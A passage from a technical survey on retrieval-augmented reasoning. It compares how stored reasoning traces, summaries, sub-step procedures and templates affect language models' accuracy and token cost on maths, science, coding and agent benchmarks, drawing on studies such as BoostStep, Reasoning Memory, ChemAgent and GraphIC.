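| Raw reasoning chains | 91.0 | 89.8 |
| Free-form summaries | 91.6 | 86.2 |
| Cards, from a library of 2,500 | 91.2 | 85.2 |
| Cards, from a library of 93,000 | 92.6 | 91.2 |

For Doubao, a model from ByteDance, no stored text did better than an empty prompt. For GPT-OSS-120B, only the largest card libraries did better, the full one by three questions and one of 60,000 cards by one. GPT-OSS-120B answered 18 more questions correctly with raw chains than with summaries, and 23 more than with cards from a small library, contrary to the usual advice to condense. A short card has no spare detail, so it may need to match the question closely, and a small library seldom contains a close match.

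### Summaries when the solver must be brief

The form of a stored trace may matter more when the solver must keep its reasoning short. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instructed models to write at most five words per step and tried to make up for the lost reasoning with stored text. Their stored summaries record the problem type, constraints, sub-goals, strategy and critical operations. They tested DeepSeek V3.2 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, retrieving one item per question from a store of 287 AIME problems from 1983 to 2022.

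| Text added to the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 136 | 2,106 |
| Fixed few-shot examples | 46.7 | 301 | 1,406 |
| Shortened traces | 46.7 | 605 | 1,455 |
| Long traces | 43.3 | 961 | 1,531 |
| Summaries | 61.7 | 607 | 2,117 |

Only summaries helped, and long traces did worst. When the model was shown a worked solution in any form, it wrote 27% to 33% less than it did unaided (see the output column) and got fewer answers right. This is probably because the model takes a worked solution as a guide to length as well as method, and a neat solution to an old AIME problem is much shorter than the working a model needs to solve a new one. With summaries, it wrote as much as it did unaided. The test is small, and summaries beat no memory by only two problems.

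The same summaries also helped two other models on AIME 2024. Brief reasoning with summaries scored 6.7 points higher than full reasoning with DeepSeek V3.2, 9.2 points higher with Qwen3.5-plus and 0.8 points higher with o4-mini.

Small models solving school maths problems did better with more detailed traces. Zhang and colleagues combined stored traces with TokenSkip, which trains a model to skip less important tokens in its reasoning. On GSM8K, long traces beat shortened ones in 16 of 18 comparisons across two models and nine compression levels, mostly by less than three points. A model that skips its own intermediate calculations probably benefits from seeing them written out in a similar problem, whereas a reasoning model on AIME can do the arithmetic and needs to know which approach to take. The researchers report gains of both 22 and 34 points for the same setting, Qwen2.5-7B at the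 strongest compression, so the ordering of long and shortened traces is more reliable than the reported sizes.

### When does stored text pay for itself?

Stored text adds input tokens and may save output tokens. Models read a prompt's tokens in parallel but write their output one token at a time, so input is cheaper. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a rule. Let Δ_in be the input tokens that the stored text adds, Δ_out the output tokens it saves, and c_in and c_out the cost of one token of each kind. The stored text pays for itself if

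$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{out}}}{\Delta_{\text{in}}}>\frac{c_{\text{in}}}{c_{\text{out}}}$$

The paper measures cost in time, but the rule works equally well with money. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B read 96 tokens and wrote 299 when it reasoned in full. With stored text and brief reasoning, it read 1,162 and wrote 187. The second method therefore uses 112 fewer output tokens and 1,066 more input tokens, a ratio of 0.105, so it saves money only if an input token costs less than about a tenth as much as an output token.

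The shorter output saved more time than the longer input added. On a single NVIDIA H20 chip, an input token took 0.136 milliseconds and an output token 11.81, a ratio of 1 to 87. At those speeds, 112 fewer output tokens and 1,066 more input tokens should save about 1,180 milliseconds per question, and the measured saving was 1,227. Processing eight questions at once narrowed the ratio to 1 to 15, which reduces the predicted saving to about 83 milliseconds per question. These figures exclude search time. The method that Zhang and colleagues prefer has a model write descriptive tags for each new question, which took 683 milliseconds and cut the saving by more than half when questions were processed one at a time.

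The same store can cost more money than it saves. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model that rewrote the traces for Arabzadeh and colleagues, costs $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, so an output token costs four times as much as an input token. At that ratio, 1,066 extra input tokens would have to save about 266 output tokens to break even, and the solver wrote only 299 to begin with. The GSM8K saving is also measured against full reasoning. Compared with brief reasoning alone, the stored text increased both input and output tokens, but it raised accuracy from 67.9% to 89.3%.

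Retrieval can save more money when a model's reasoning is longer. Arabzadeh and colleagues report the average cost per question over their three benchmarks, using the best-scoring rewrite. GPT-5's cost fell 15%, from 1.22 cents without retrieval to 1.04 cents, while its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.5%. At that rate, the most expensive rewrite, which cost $27, would pay for itself after about 15,000 questions. GPT-OSS-120B's cost barely changed, from 0.10 to 0.09 cents, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's increased. Whole traces were the most expensive option for all three models.

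Other systems have produced similar savings. With Zhao and colleagues' cards, costs on maths questions fell by 17% to 54% for three strong models, and accuracy stayed within a point of the unaided score. The maths prompt also included an instruction to reason concisely, which may account for part of the reduction. In programming, where the prompt contained only the cards and the problem, costs fell by 15% and 6% for two of the models and rose by 5% for the third. *Retrieval-of-Thought* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) links stored steps in a graph and assembles a template for each question from them, which cut costs by up to 59% without losing accuracy.

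Text that never changes is even cheaper, because a provider can process the start of a prompt once and reuse the result, which is called caching. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use this for agents in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*. A coding agent reads the records of 35 to 50 training tasks and writes a single set of rules, 40 to 130 lines long, that goes at the start of every prompt. Writing the rules cost between $1.28 and $2.44 for each of the two customer-service domains where they calculated the cost. One rule requires a shop's customer-service agent to check that the customer has given an email address before looking up the account. Skipping this check had caused 17 of the 18 tool errors in the records.

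GPT-5.4-mini, given such rules and with its reasoning mode turned off, completed 78.7% of the household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, compared with 56.7% without the rules and 71.3% with reasoning. It wrote 832 tokens per task, down from 3,723 with reasoning. On telephone-support tasks, the rules raised its success rate from 19.2% to 33.3%, but reasoning reached 45.0%. Those tasks depend on long chains of details about one customer's line and plan, which no fixed text can list in advance.

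Here, the agent didn't even need reasoning in the records to write its rules. Rules written from records without reasoning scored ten points higher on spreadsheet tasks than rules written from records with it, and five points lower on the shop tasks. The agent wrote each set only once, so chance may explain part of both gaps. Records of an agent's work already show which actions failed, whereas a wrong answer to a maths question doesn't show which step went wrong. This may be why *ContraPrompt* needed the chains of thought and Singh and colleagues didn't.

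## Do stored sub-steps help more than stored whole solutions?

Step lists, summaries and templates all describe a whole solution, so the retriever has to find an old question that resembles the entire new one. A store can instead hold separate sub-steps, each saved under its own sub-question, so the solver can look up help for the step it is working on. In tests, two systems scored about two to three points higher with sub-steps than with whole solutions, but two others did no better with sub-steps than with simpler examples. In most of these tests, a person or a different model wrote the stored steps.

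### Fixed prompts that split a question

Researchers put decompositions into prompts before anyone stored them in bulk. Wang, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Self-prompted Chain-of-Thought on Large Language Models*, describe two early methods, least-to-most prompting and self-ask. In least-to-most prompting, the model lists the sub-questions of a problem and then solves them in order. An exemplar for the pens question would list its three sub-questions, on groups, cost and discount, and answer each in turn. A self-ask exemplar also shows the decision to split. It contains a statement that a follow-up question is needed, then that question and its intermediate answer, and repeats these steps until the final answer.

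*Decomposed Prompting* (2022) gives each kind of sub-task its own prompt and examples. It reports gains on multi-hop questions, which need several facts from different places. On HotpotQA, a set of such questions based on Wikipedia, the gains came mostly with smaller models.

In all these methods, people write the examples once and the prompt repeats them for every question, so the model sees only a few ways of splitting a problem. The pens exemplar doesn't help much with the question of which of two shops is cheaper, which requires working out two totals and comparing them. Multi-hop questions vary just as much. The MuSiQue dataset contains 25,000 questions that need two to four look-ups, in six different arrangements. In some, each look-up depends on the previous answer, and in others, the last look-up depends on two separate answers.

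Splitting a question well can matter a great deal. In *MuSiQue* (2021), training one model with the correct decompositions raised its answer score by 9.4 points, though the score was still below people's.

### Why a step can carry over when a question doesn't

Suppose a train fare of £240 drops by 10%, and Ana saves £27 a week. How many weeks will she need to save for the ticket? A retriever that compares whole questions would probably miss the question about pens, because the two have little in common. But the solver has to take 10% off £240, and the store holds the sub-question "What is £8 with 10% off?" with its working. The same method gives a fare of £216, which Ana can save in eight weeks.

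Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BoostStep*, give a pair of competition problems whose questions have a similarity of only 0.01. One step in each solution has a similarity of 0.81, because both solutions square the expression x + 1/x. They also argue that models go wrong in single steps rather than in the overall approach. They gave GPT-4o-mini a correct solution and asked which of the two had caused the error in a failed attempt. It attributed 91.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and 99.2% of GPT-4o's to a single step. These figures rest only on GPT-4o-mini's judgment, and a bad approach also first appears as a bad step, so the two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart.

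Two software bugs with the same symptom can have different causes, so the record of one repair can mislead an agent working on the other. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) therefore proposes storing and retrieving memories for each stage of a repair instead of for the whole task.

*Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) describes an agent that needed memories of both a whole task and a sub-task. It had to approve the current month's payment requests in the app Venmo and then withdraw the balance. Without memory, it approved requests from outside the month. A stored workflow for the whole task corrected that, but the agent then made an error in handling dates and used up its remaining steps trying to fix it. A stored sub-task with a working way to read the dates got it past this error, but it still needed a third memory, about how to call the app's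 functions, to finish.

Steps can also look alike but mean different things. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of the letter p, which may stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another. Its system avoids this confusion by first finding similar questions and then searching only among their steps. However, it would also miss the discount step in the pens question when the new question is about train fares.

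### Steps and whole solutions from the same collection

Zhang and colleagues directly compared stored sub-steps with stored whole solutions in BoostStep. The examples came from PRM800K, a public set of step-by-step solutions to maths problems, which GPT-4o had divided into steps. In the whole-solution version, the solver read the four stored problems most similar to the new one, with their solutions.

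In the step version, the solver first drafts its next step without help. A program then searches the collection for a similar step and shows the solver the stored problem with its solution up to that step. The solver then writes the step again. If no stored step has a similarity of at least 0.7, the solver gets no example.

Averaged over seven maths benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 66.0% with no examples, 67.2% with whole solutions as examples and 70.6% with individual steps. Variations on three of the benchmarks help explain why steps worked better.

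| What GPT-4o read | AMC 12 (%) | AMC 10 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 53.6 | 55.8 | 73.4 | 60.9 |
| Four whole solutions | 56.5 | 56.7 | 73.8 | 62.3 |
| Steps, found by searching with the question and all earlier steps | 56.5 | 58.1 | 73.8 | 62.8 |
| Steps, found by searching with the previous step | 57.2 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 62.6 |
| Steps, found by searching with a trial step | 63.0 | 60.4 | 76.4 | 66.6 |

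Without the trial step, retrieved steps beat whole solutions by at most half a point. The trial step added about four more points, which suggests that stored steps help little unless the solver can describe what it is about to do.

The trial step also gives the solver a second attempt at everything it writes, which alone could raise its score. But when the researchers cut the stored solutions at every full stop instead of at complete steps, and changed nothing else, the average was only 63.1%. This counts against that explanation, because GPT-4o still had its second attempt but read less useful fragments.

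Whole solutions also did more damage than steps when they were a poor match for the question. When GPT-4o received the fourth most similar item instead of the most similar on the hardest MATH questions, whole solutions lowered its score from 50.7% to 46.3%, while steps raised it to 52.2%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 attempted each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems three times, scoring 80.0% alone, 70.0% with whole solutions and 82.2% with steps. Steps added only two right answers in 90 attempts, so their main benefit for DeepSeek-R1 was avoiding the nine right answers that whole solutions lost.

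### Reasoning Memory

Wu and colleagues applied the idea on a much larger scale in a system named Reasoning Memory. They started with a public NVIDIA collection of almost 25 million solutions in mathematics, science and programming, and kept one per question, which left about 3.2 million traces written by DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B then read each trace and listed the general sub-questions behind it, leaving out specific numbers where it could. For each sub-question, it wrote a short first-person procedure, with openings such as "For problems like this, I should". Each trace yielded 10.5 sub-questions on average, which produced the store's 32 million pairs of sub-questions and procedures.

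One stored problem is about a museum that prints ticket codes in an unknown number base. Its sub-questions include how to convert a number from any base to base 10 and how to check that a number is the product of two distinct primes. The conversion procedure was useful on an AIME 2025 problem that asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97.

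Converting the numbers gives b + 7 and 9b + 7. The first divides the second only if it also divides 56, because 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56. The only divisors of 56 above 16 are 28 and 56, so b is 21 or 49, and the answer is their sum, 70. The stored procedure covers only the conversion, so the solver had to find the divisibility argument itself.

#### Searching from inside the reasoning

A long question makes a poor search query for a store of sub-questions, so the solver writes its own query. The program starts the solver's thinking with a sentence about looking for a similar basic problem to help with the current step, then uses the solver's next sentence as the query. On the AIME problem, the query was what 17 in base b equals in decimal. An embedding model finds the closest stored sub-questions, and the program inserts their procedures into the solver's thinking as hints.

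The solver reads only one procedure per attempt. Each procedure guides its own group of attempts, so a poor match harms only that group. With a budget of eight samples, the system retrieves three procedures and draws two samples for each, using six of the eight. With a budget of 30, it retrieves ten procedures and draws three samples for each.

The program then discards the longest attempts, because a model that is unsure tends to backtrack and write more. An attempt of length r gets the score

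$$\tilde r=\frac{r_{\max}-r}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

where r_max and r_min are the longest and shortest attempts at that question. Suppose procedure A leads to attempts of 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, procedure B to 6,000 and 8,000, and procedure C to 13,500 and 14,000. The scores are 1.0 and 0.9 for A, 0.8 and 0.6 for B, and 0.05 and 0 for C. The program drops any procedure with an average score of 0.1 or less, which removes C, and keeps the four shortest attempts from the rest. The reported accuracy is the share of these four that are right, so it measures a typical attempt and not a vote.

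#### Results

Three open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, OpenThinker3-7B and Qwen3-32B) answered AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and two sets of LiveCodeBench problems. The table gives average accuracy over these six benchmarks with a budget of eight samples.

| Method | Distill-Llama-8B (%) | OpenThinker3-7B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, all samples | 41.3 | 45.4 | 63.4 | 50.0 |
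| No retrieval, shorter half of the samples | 43.5 | 52.6 | 63.8 | 53.3 |
| Openings of three retrieved traces | 36.2 | 42.4 | 54.6 | 44.4 |
| Summary of one retrieved trace | 38.1 | 43.3 | 53.9 | 45.1 |
| Retrieved ReasonFlux template | 40.4 | 44.0 | 54.6 | 46.3 |
| Pages from a Google search | 42.2 | 45.1 | 66.1 | 51.1 |
| Reasoning Memory | 45.5 | 59.3 | 69.3 | 58.0 |

Reasoning Memory scored eight points higher than the solvers did without retrieval. Keeping the shorter attempts accounts for 3.3 of those points, since it raised the average to 53.3% without any stored text. The procedures added the other 4.7 points under an equal sampling budget.

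With a budget of 30 samples, the scores were 59.8% with procedures and 54.9% without, a similar gap. Wu and colleagues report these results as relative gains of 19.5% over no retrieval and 8.9% over the equal-budget baseline, which are equivalent to 9.8 and 4.9 percentage points. Across both budgets, Reasoning Memory beat the equal-budget baseline in 34 of 36 comparisons. The two exceptions were Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond.

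Retrieved traces, summaries and templates lowered accuracy for all three solvers. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B scored 58.6% with no retrieval and 40.8% with the openings of three traces. This is not quite a test of whole solutions, because the solver read only the first 256 tokens of each trace, which usually outline the plan and leave out the working. The summaries covered a whole trace and did almost as badly. Choosing shorter attempts raised the summaries' average on three of the benchmarks only from 40.5% to 41.5%.

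Some of Reasoning Memory's lead could come from how it starts the solver's thinking. Wu and colleagues tested this by keeping the opening sentence and search query but inserting no procedure. With a budget of 30 samples, this lowered OpenThinker3-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 64.7% to 54.7%, while including the procedures raised it to 75.8%. The corresponding scores for Distill-Llama-8B were 54.8%, 55.5% and 57.5%, so the procedures helped it far less.

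Majority voting over the same number of samples was also close for that model, scoring 47.2% on GPQA-Diamond against 46.1% for Reasoning Memory, though it did worse on AIME 2024. The scores aren't quite comparable, because the vote submits one answer per question while the Reasoning Memory score averages several attempts.

### How much of the gain comes from splitting?

Reasoning Memory differs from ordinary retrieval in several ways at once, so the table above can't show what the sub-steps contributed. Wu and colleagues removed parts of Reasoning Memory one at a time and tested each version on Distill-Llama-8B with a budget of 30 samples. The first row comes from their main results for the same model and budget.

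| Version | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench, older set (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, shortest attempts kept | 54.8 | 44.7 | 28.2 | 42.6 |
| One procedure for each whole trace | 55.1 | 43.3 | 30.8 | 43.1 |
| Sub-steps, found by searching with the original question | 56.7 | 45.3 | 29.5 | 43.8 |
| Sub-steps, found with the solver's own query (full system) | 57.5 | 46.1 | 31.0 | 44.9 |

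Splitting the traces into sub-steps added 1.8 points, or about six questions out of 340, and letting the solver phrase the query added 1.1. The gain from splitting came from AIME 2024 (2.4 points) and GPQA-Diamond (2.8 points), with almost none from LiveCodeBench. That gain is small, but it is most of what retrieval added for this model. Retrieval added 2.3 points in total, compared with half a point when each whole trace was stored as one procedure.

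Even the 1.8 points may not come from smaller steps alone. Splitting multiplies the number of entries by about ten, and a larger store is more likely to hold a close match. The solver's query also describes a sub-problem, so if the version without splitting used the same query, it had to match a sub-problem against whole questions. The tests also don't show how much of the other two solvers' larger gains from retrieval came from splitting.

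The procedures seem to carry over between subjects. When Wu and colleagues restricted the store to one subject, programming traces helped more than mathematics traces on all three benchmarks, including AIME. They suggest that programming traces teach general habits, such as listing cases and keeping track of constraints. A store covering all subjects did even better in mathematics and programming.

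The solver can get a right answer without using the retrieved procedure. In one question, 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and the solver must find how many students the school has. The solver's query was sensible, but the closest stored sub-question was about dividing 3.6 by 1.6. The solver correctly answered 1,251 by multiplying 834 by 3/2, without using the retrieved advice about decimals. In a failed case, the solver put particular numbers into its query and retrieved irrelevant procedures.

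None of the three solvers wrote the traces. Distill-Llama-8B comes closest to having done so, because its developers trained it on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Under an equal budget, it gained 2.0 points from retrieval, compared with 6.7 for OpenThinker3-7B and 5.5 for Qwen3-32B.

Wu and colleagues also tested an NVIDIA model that had probably trained on a version of the same collection. On a budget of 30 samples, it averaged 54.6% across three benchmarks with the procedures and 54.5% with shorter attempts alone. If a model has already learned from a set of traces, reading extracts from them may add little. A store of the model's own traces could have the same limit, although its successful reasoning on a rare kind of problem might still be worth saving.

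### Steps joined into a new template

A question usually needs several steps in a sensible order, which a store of separate steps doesn't supply. In Retrieval-of-Thought, Ahmed and colleagues try to supply that order by splitting about 3,340 templates from a later version of ReasonFlux into steps and linking the steps in a graph. The links join consecutive steps of the same template and similar steps in different templates.

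For a new question, the program picks a starting step and then repeatedly moves to the linked step with the highest score, up to eight steps. The score is

$$R=R_Q+R_F$$

where R_Q is the cosine similarity between the step and the question. R_F is 1 if the step comes next in the current template and 0 otherwise.

This rule leaves little room for recombining steps. A step from another template can score at most 1, the maximum cosine similarity, while the next step in the current template scores above 1 whenever its similarity to the question is positive. The path should therefore nearly always follow one stored template to its end before jumping to another, so the result is closer to a whole template than the design suggests.

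The detailed results fit this reading. The table below shows the accuracy of each of five sizes of Qwen3, averaged over three years of AIME and the 2023 AMC (112 problems in total). The assembled steps go either into the prompt or directly into the model's thinking.

| Solver | No template (%) | Whole templates (%) | Assembled steps in the prompt (%) | Assembled steps in the thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
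| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.6 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.2 | 43.3 | 41.6 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 66.6 | 65.2 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.7 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.2 | 80.4 | 74.0 | 68.9 |

Whole templates did better than assembled steps in the prompt for four of the five models. Putting the steps into the model's thinking shortened the output but usually lowered accuracy. The 59% cut in cost that Ahmed and colleagues report was for Qwen3-0.6B, whose accuracy fell from 16.6% to 5.4%. Their running text gives 83% for Qwen3-8B, but their detailed results average 62.5%.

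On GPQA science questions, adding steps assembled from a graph of worked explanations to the prompt raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.2 points for four of the five models and lowered it by 4.7 points for the other. These tests are too small to settle whether separate steps help more than whole solutions, but they show no sign of a large advantage.

### Sub-tasks in chemistry

*ChemAgent* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a library of sub-tasks for university chemistry problems. A model reads each practice problem with its textbook solution, lists the known conditions, and divides the solution into sub-tasks with their own worked answers. For a new problem, the solver makes a plan, then retrieves up to four similar sub-tasks for each part. If the library has nothing similar, the solver invents practice problems on the topic. It can also add its own solved sub-tasks to the library.

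ChemAgent raised GPT-4's score on one of four problem sets from 28.2% to 74.4%. The lower score is for GPT-4 answering directly, whereas ChemAgent also plans, writes code and checks its own results. Its memory contributes much less. With the checking turned off, GPT-4 solved 118 of the 229 problems in the four sets without any memory and 123 with all of it.

Retrieved sub-tasks helped no more overall than fixed examples. When Tang and colleagues replaced the retrieved sub-tasks with two fixed examples written by people, and kept the other kinds of memory, GPT-4 solved the same number of problems, 123. The fixed examples did better on one set (29 problems against 24) and worse on another (11 against 15). The researchers suggest that the carefully written examples suited the first set, which covers a narrow range of topics. A library built from a few dozen problems may also be too small to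 hold a good match for every sub-task.

Retrieved examples can closely match a sub-task and still mislead. In one failure, the sub-task asked for the change in entropy during a compression. The problem described a reversible process in which no heat flows, so the entropy doesn't change. The retrieved examples were also about entropy change, but they followed a different method.

Scores also depended on which model wrote the stored sub-tasks. On a set of 49 problems, GPT-4 scored 44.9% with sub-tasks and plans it had written itself and 36.7% with GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 scored 13.3% with GPT-4's and 11.2% with its own. GPT-4 did worst when the two libraries were mixed, scoring 28.6%. Tang and colleagues suspect that two different accounts of the same step confused the solver.

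### Reusing decompositions on multi-hop questions

When a model reuses a past decomposition of a multi-hop question, it mainly reuses the arrangement of the sub-questions. For example, to find where a film's director was born, a model identifies the director and then finds that person's birthplace. These sub-questions are easy to separate, which makes multi-hop questions seem ideal for reuse, but their answers are facts about one film.

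Wang and colleagues came closest to testing a model's own decompositions as exemplars. GPT-3.5 writes a short passage about a topic, asks a question that the passage answers, and checks that it can answer the question. It then writes a passage about that answer and asks a second question. Joining these questions and answers produces questions with two to four steps whose correct decomposition is already known. For each new question, the program takes one similar example from each of eight clusters and shows its steps in order.

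The solver had no documents to consult and had to answer from memory. The scores are the percentages of answers that matched exactly.

| Examples in GPT-3.5's prompt | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 22.4 |
| Auto-CoT's model-written chains | 8.1 | 26.1 |
| Hand-written chains | 12.3 | 32.4 |
| Its own invented questions with their steps | 14.5 | 33.2 |

The model's own examples beat the hand-written ones by 2.2 and 0.8 points. But they were whole examples about invented questions, so the experiment doesn't compare sub-steps with whole solutions or show what a record of questions the model has actually faced would add. A separate test found no benefit from matching the arrangement of the steps. The average over four datasets was 24.8% when the researchers preferred examples of the new question's apparent type, and 26.1% when they ignored type. They inferred the type from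 similar questions, so some guesses were probably wrong.

Later systems have used decompositions in training instead. *SEARCH-R* (2026) selects 300 sets of sub-questions that led to correct answers and fine-tunes a model on them. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), the model works through MuSiQue's sub-questions in turn in training, using its earlier answers, but answers the test questions without any decomposition. Neither system puts the model's past decompositions into the prompt, so their results can't show whether retrieving them would help.

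## How should the right past trace be chosen?

By default, most of the systems described so far return the few stored questions with the highest cosine similarity to the new one. That score measures how alike two questions read, but questions that read alike can need different methods, so the retrieved traces may not help.

*GraphIC* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives an example. Marissa walks four miles of a 12-mile trail in the first hour and two in the second, and wants to know how fast she must walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour overall. The whole hike must take three hours, so she has one hour left for the last 6 miles and must walk at 6 miles per hour. A search with BERT embeddings returned questions about another hiker and a relay race, whose answers are a time and a distance. Given these examples, the solver miscounted the hours and concluded that Marissa had none left.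 It got the right answer when the examples were about stuffing 1,500 envelopes in eight hours and pricing toys. Their solutions, like Marissa's, subtract a known part from a total and divide what remains.

### Similar questions against dissimilar ones

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* tests how often similarity is a poor guide for choosing examples. For each test question, the researchers built one prompt from the most similar training questions and another from the least similar. They compared both with an unselected set of examples and averaged the results over five models.

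On BANKING77, where a model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 intents, the most similar examples consistently worked better than the least similar. On geometry, number theory and the detective-novel questions, the most similar examples consistently did worse than either of the other sets. The results were the same for ordinary and reasoning models.

The likely reason is that two similar messages to a bank usually have the same label, which the solver can copy. A geometry solution helps only if its method also fits the new question. One test question was about the altitude of a right-angled triangle, and the search found a problem about a chain of triangles with 60° angles. The solution to that problem relies on a 1:2 ratio of sides that doesn't hold in the new triangle.

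The result doesn't mean that any unrelated example will do, because the candidates for a geometry question all came from the geometry training set, so even the least similar example was a geometry problem. The prompts also contained dozens of examples, and that many near neighbours probably repeat a few types of problem. The similar examples were ordered from most to least similar, and the dissimilar ones from least to most.

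Tests with fewer examples give mixed results. The table compares random examples with examples chosen by question-embedding search, by keyword search, and by each study's proposed method. The keyword search is BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

| Study | Solver | Random | Question embeddings | Keyword search | Proposed method |
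|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Qiu, four datasets | GPT-3.5 | 61.6 | 63.9 | not run | 65.1 (the model chooses) |
| Zhang and colleagues, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning briefly | 50.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 56.2 (tags) |
| Fu and colleagues, four datasets | GPT-4o-mini | 75.5 | 74.9 | 75.7 | 78.3 (reasoning graphs) |
| Fu and colleagues, four datasets | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 70.8 (reasoning graphs) |

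Selecting examples by question embedding beat random selection by two or three points in the first two rows and did worse in the others. The embedding model may explain part of this. Li and Qiu used a descendant of Sentence-BERT, which was trained to compare sentences, while Fu and colleagues used plain BERT. But a better embedding model doesn't fully solve the problem, because *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* used a recent one and selecting by similarity still failed. Where similarity helps, some of the gain may come from near-duplicates.

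### Letting the model choose

Memory-of-Thought uses an embedding model to find the ten stored questions closest to the new one in each of the store's four clusters. It then gives GPT-3.5 the new question with each list and prompts it to choose the most helpful, which adds four model calls per new question. The prompts leave out the stored reasoning and answers, because Li and Qiu found that adding them hardly changed GPT-3.5's choices.

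On DROP, random examples scored 57.5, the embedding search 64.7 and the model's choice 65.7. On the other three datasets, the embedding search gained only 0.7 points on average over random examples, and the model's choice added another 1.3. The model's choice beat the embedding search on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.9 points, which is stronger evidence of a real effect than a lead on one dataset would be. Changing the embedding model mattered less, with three models averaging between 63.5 and 63.9.

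Li and Qiu argue that a single vector can't capture the logic that links a question to a helpful example. They may be right, but a model given only the questions must infer what the stored solutions contain.

### Matching descriptions of the method

Zhang and colleagues, whose summaries helped models that had to reason briefly, have a model tag each stored problem with its field of knowledge, type, difficulty and the strategies that solve it. The model writes the same kinds of tags for a new question, and the search compares embeddings of the tags instead of the questions.

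The model has the verified answer when it tags a stored problem, but only the question when it tags a new one. It therefore has to predict which strategy the new problem needs, and a wrong prediction will retrieve the wrong examples.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 56.2% of MATH-500 questions correctly with stored text chosen by tags, 50.2% with random stored text, and 43.0% with none. More than half of the 13.2-point gain therefore didn't depend on choosing well. Much of that portion probably came from two other differences. The prompt without stored text limits each step to five words, while the prompt with it asks only for concise reasoning. The solver also wrote more with stored text, averaging 460 tokens compared with 100 without it in the main experiment on the same questions. In that experiment, it scored 71.0% with stored text, slightly less than the 72.8% it reached by reasoning in full without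 it.

The comparisons among search methods are cleaner because every version had stored text. Searching by tags solved 15 more problems out of 500 than searching by question embeddings, and eight more than keyword search. Keyword search took only about a millisecond per question, far less time than writing the tags, so it is the better choice when speed matters.

Fu and colleagues' results raise a doubt about tags. One method they tested, Skill-kNN, is similar to Zhang and colleagues' approach. A model describes the skills each question needs, and the search compares the descriptions. Skill-kNN scored 75.5 with GPT-4o-mini and 65.7 with Llama-3.1-8B, no better than random examples. Tags may help more when the solver has to be brief, or they may just have worked better on that one benchmark.

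### Comparing the reasoning itself

GraphIC compares solutions instead of questions. A model rewrites each stored solution as a list of operations, such as "add 20 and 0.3", and a program turns the list into a graph. Each operation is a point, with arrows to the operations that use its result. The graph leaves out the numbers, so the graph for the envelopes looks like the graph for the hike.

A new question has no solution yet, so the model first writes a draft, which the program converts in the same way. The draft doesn't have to be correct, because it only guides the search and isn't given to the solver. Fu and colleagues argue that a wrong draft usually still contains some of the right steps.

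To score a stored solution against the draft, the program first works out which operations tend to follow which. Let x_i be the embedding of step i's label, and z_i the sum of the embeddings of the steps that feed into it. In the simplified version of the method, the program finds a matrix W, of fixed overall size 1, that makes this sum as large as possible for the stored solution G:

$$A(W;G)=\sum_i z_i^{\top}Wx_i$$

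It then computes the same sum for the draft, using the stored solution's W. A high score means the draft's operations follow one another in an order similar to the stored solution's.

Suppose the embedding of "add" is (1, 0) and that of "multiply" is (0, 1), and a stored solution adds and then multiplies. The sum has one term, which picks out the top right entry of W, so the best W has a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. A draft that adds and then multiplies scores 1, while one that multiplies and then adds picks out the bottom left entry and scores 0. Averaging the embeddings of the steps would give both drafts the same vector, (0.5, 0.5), and lose the order. The full method also uses steps further back and restricts W to a form that is quick to compute.

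The score can change when the stored solution and the draft swap places. Fu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because one problem may be part of another, and a solution to the larger problem covers the smaller one but not vice versa. When they used ten GSM8K questions as examples for one another, question A often helped with B more than B helped with A.

The tests used eight examples per prompt on GSM8K, AQuA, a programming benchmark and the ProofWriter logic puzzles. The gain over random examples was 2.7 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, but it varied widely by dataset. Llama went from 76.1% to 84.3% on the logic puzzles but only from 78.9% to 80.0% on GSM8K, where five random draws had a standard deviation of 0.9. With each model, only one of the five other methods that needed no training beat random examples, and by less than 0.2 points.

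For Llama-3.1-8B, searching by the text of the operation lists instead of the text of the questions raised the average from 64.8% to 68.0% without using graphs, which is just over half of the full method's gain. Comparing graphs by ordinary cosine similarity raised the average to 69.3%, and adding the order-sensitive score and the steps further back raised it to 70.8%. A store of a model's own traces already contains the reasoning, so its owner could try the first change by generating only one draft for each new question.

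### Searching again after a first answer

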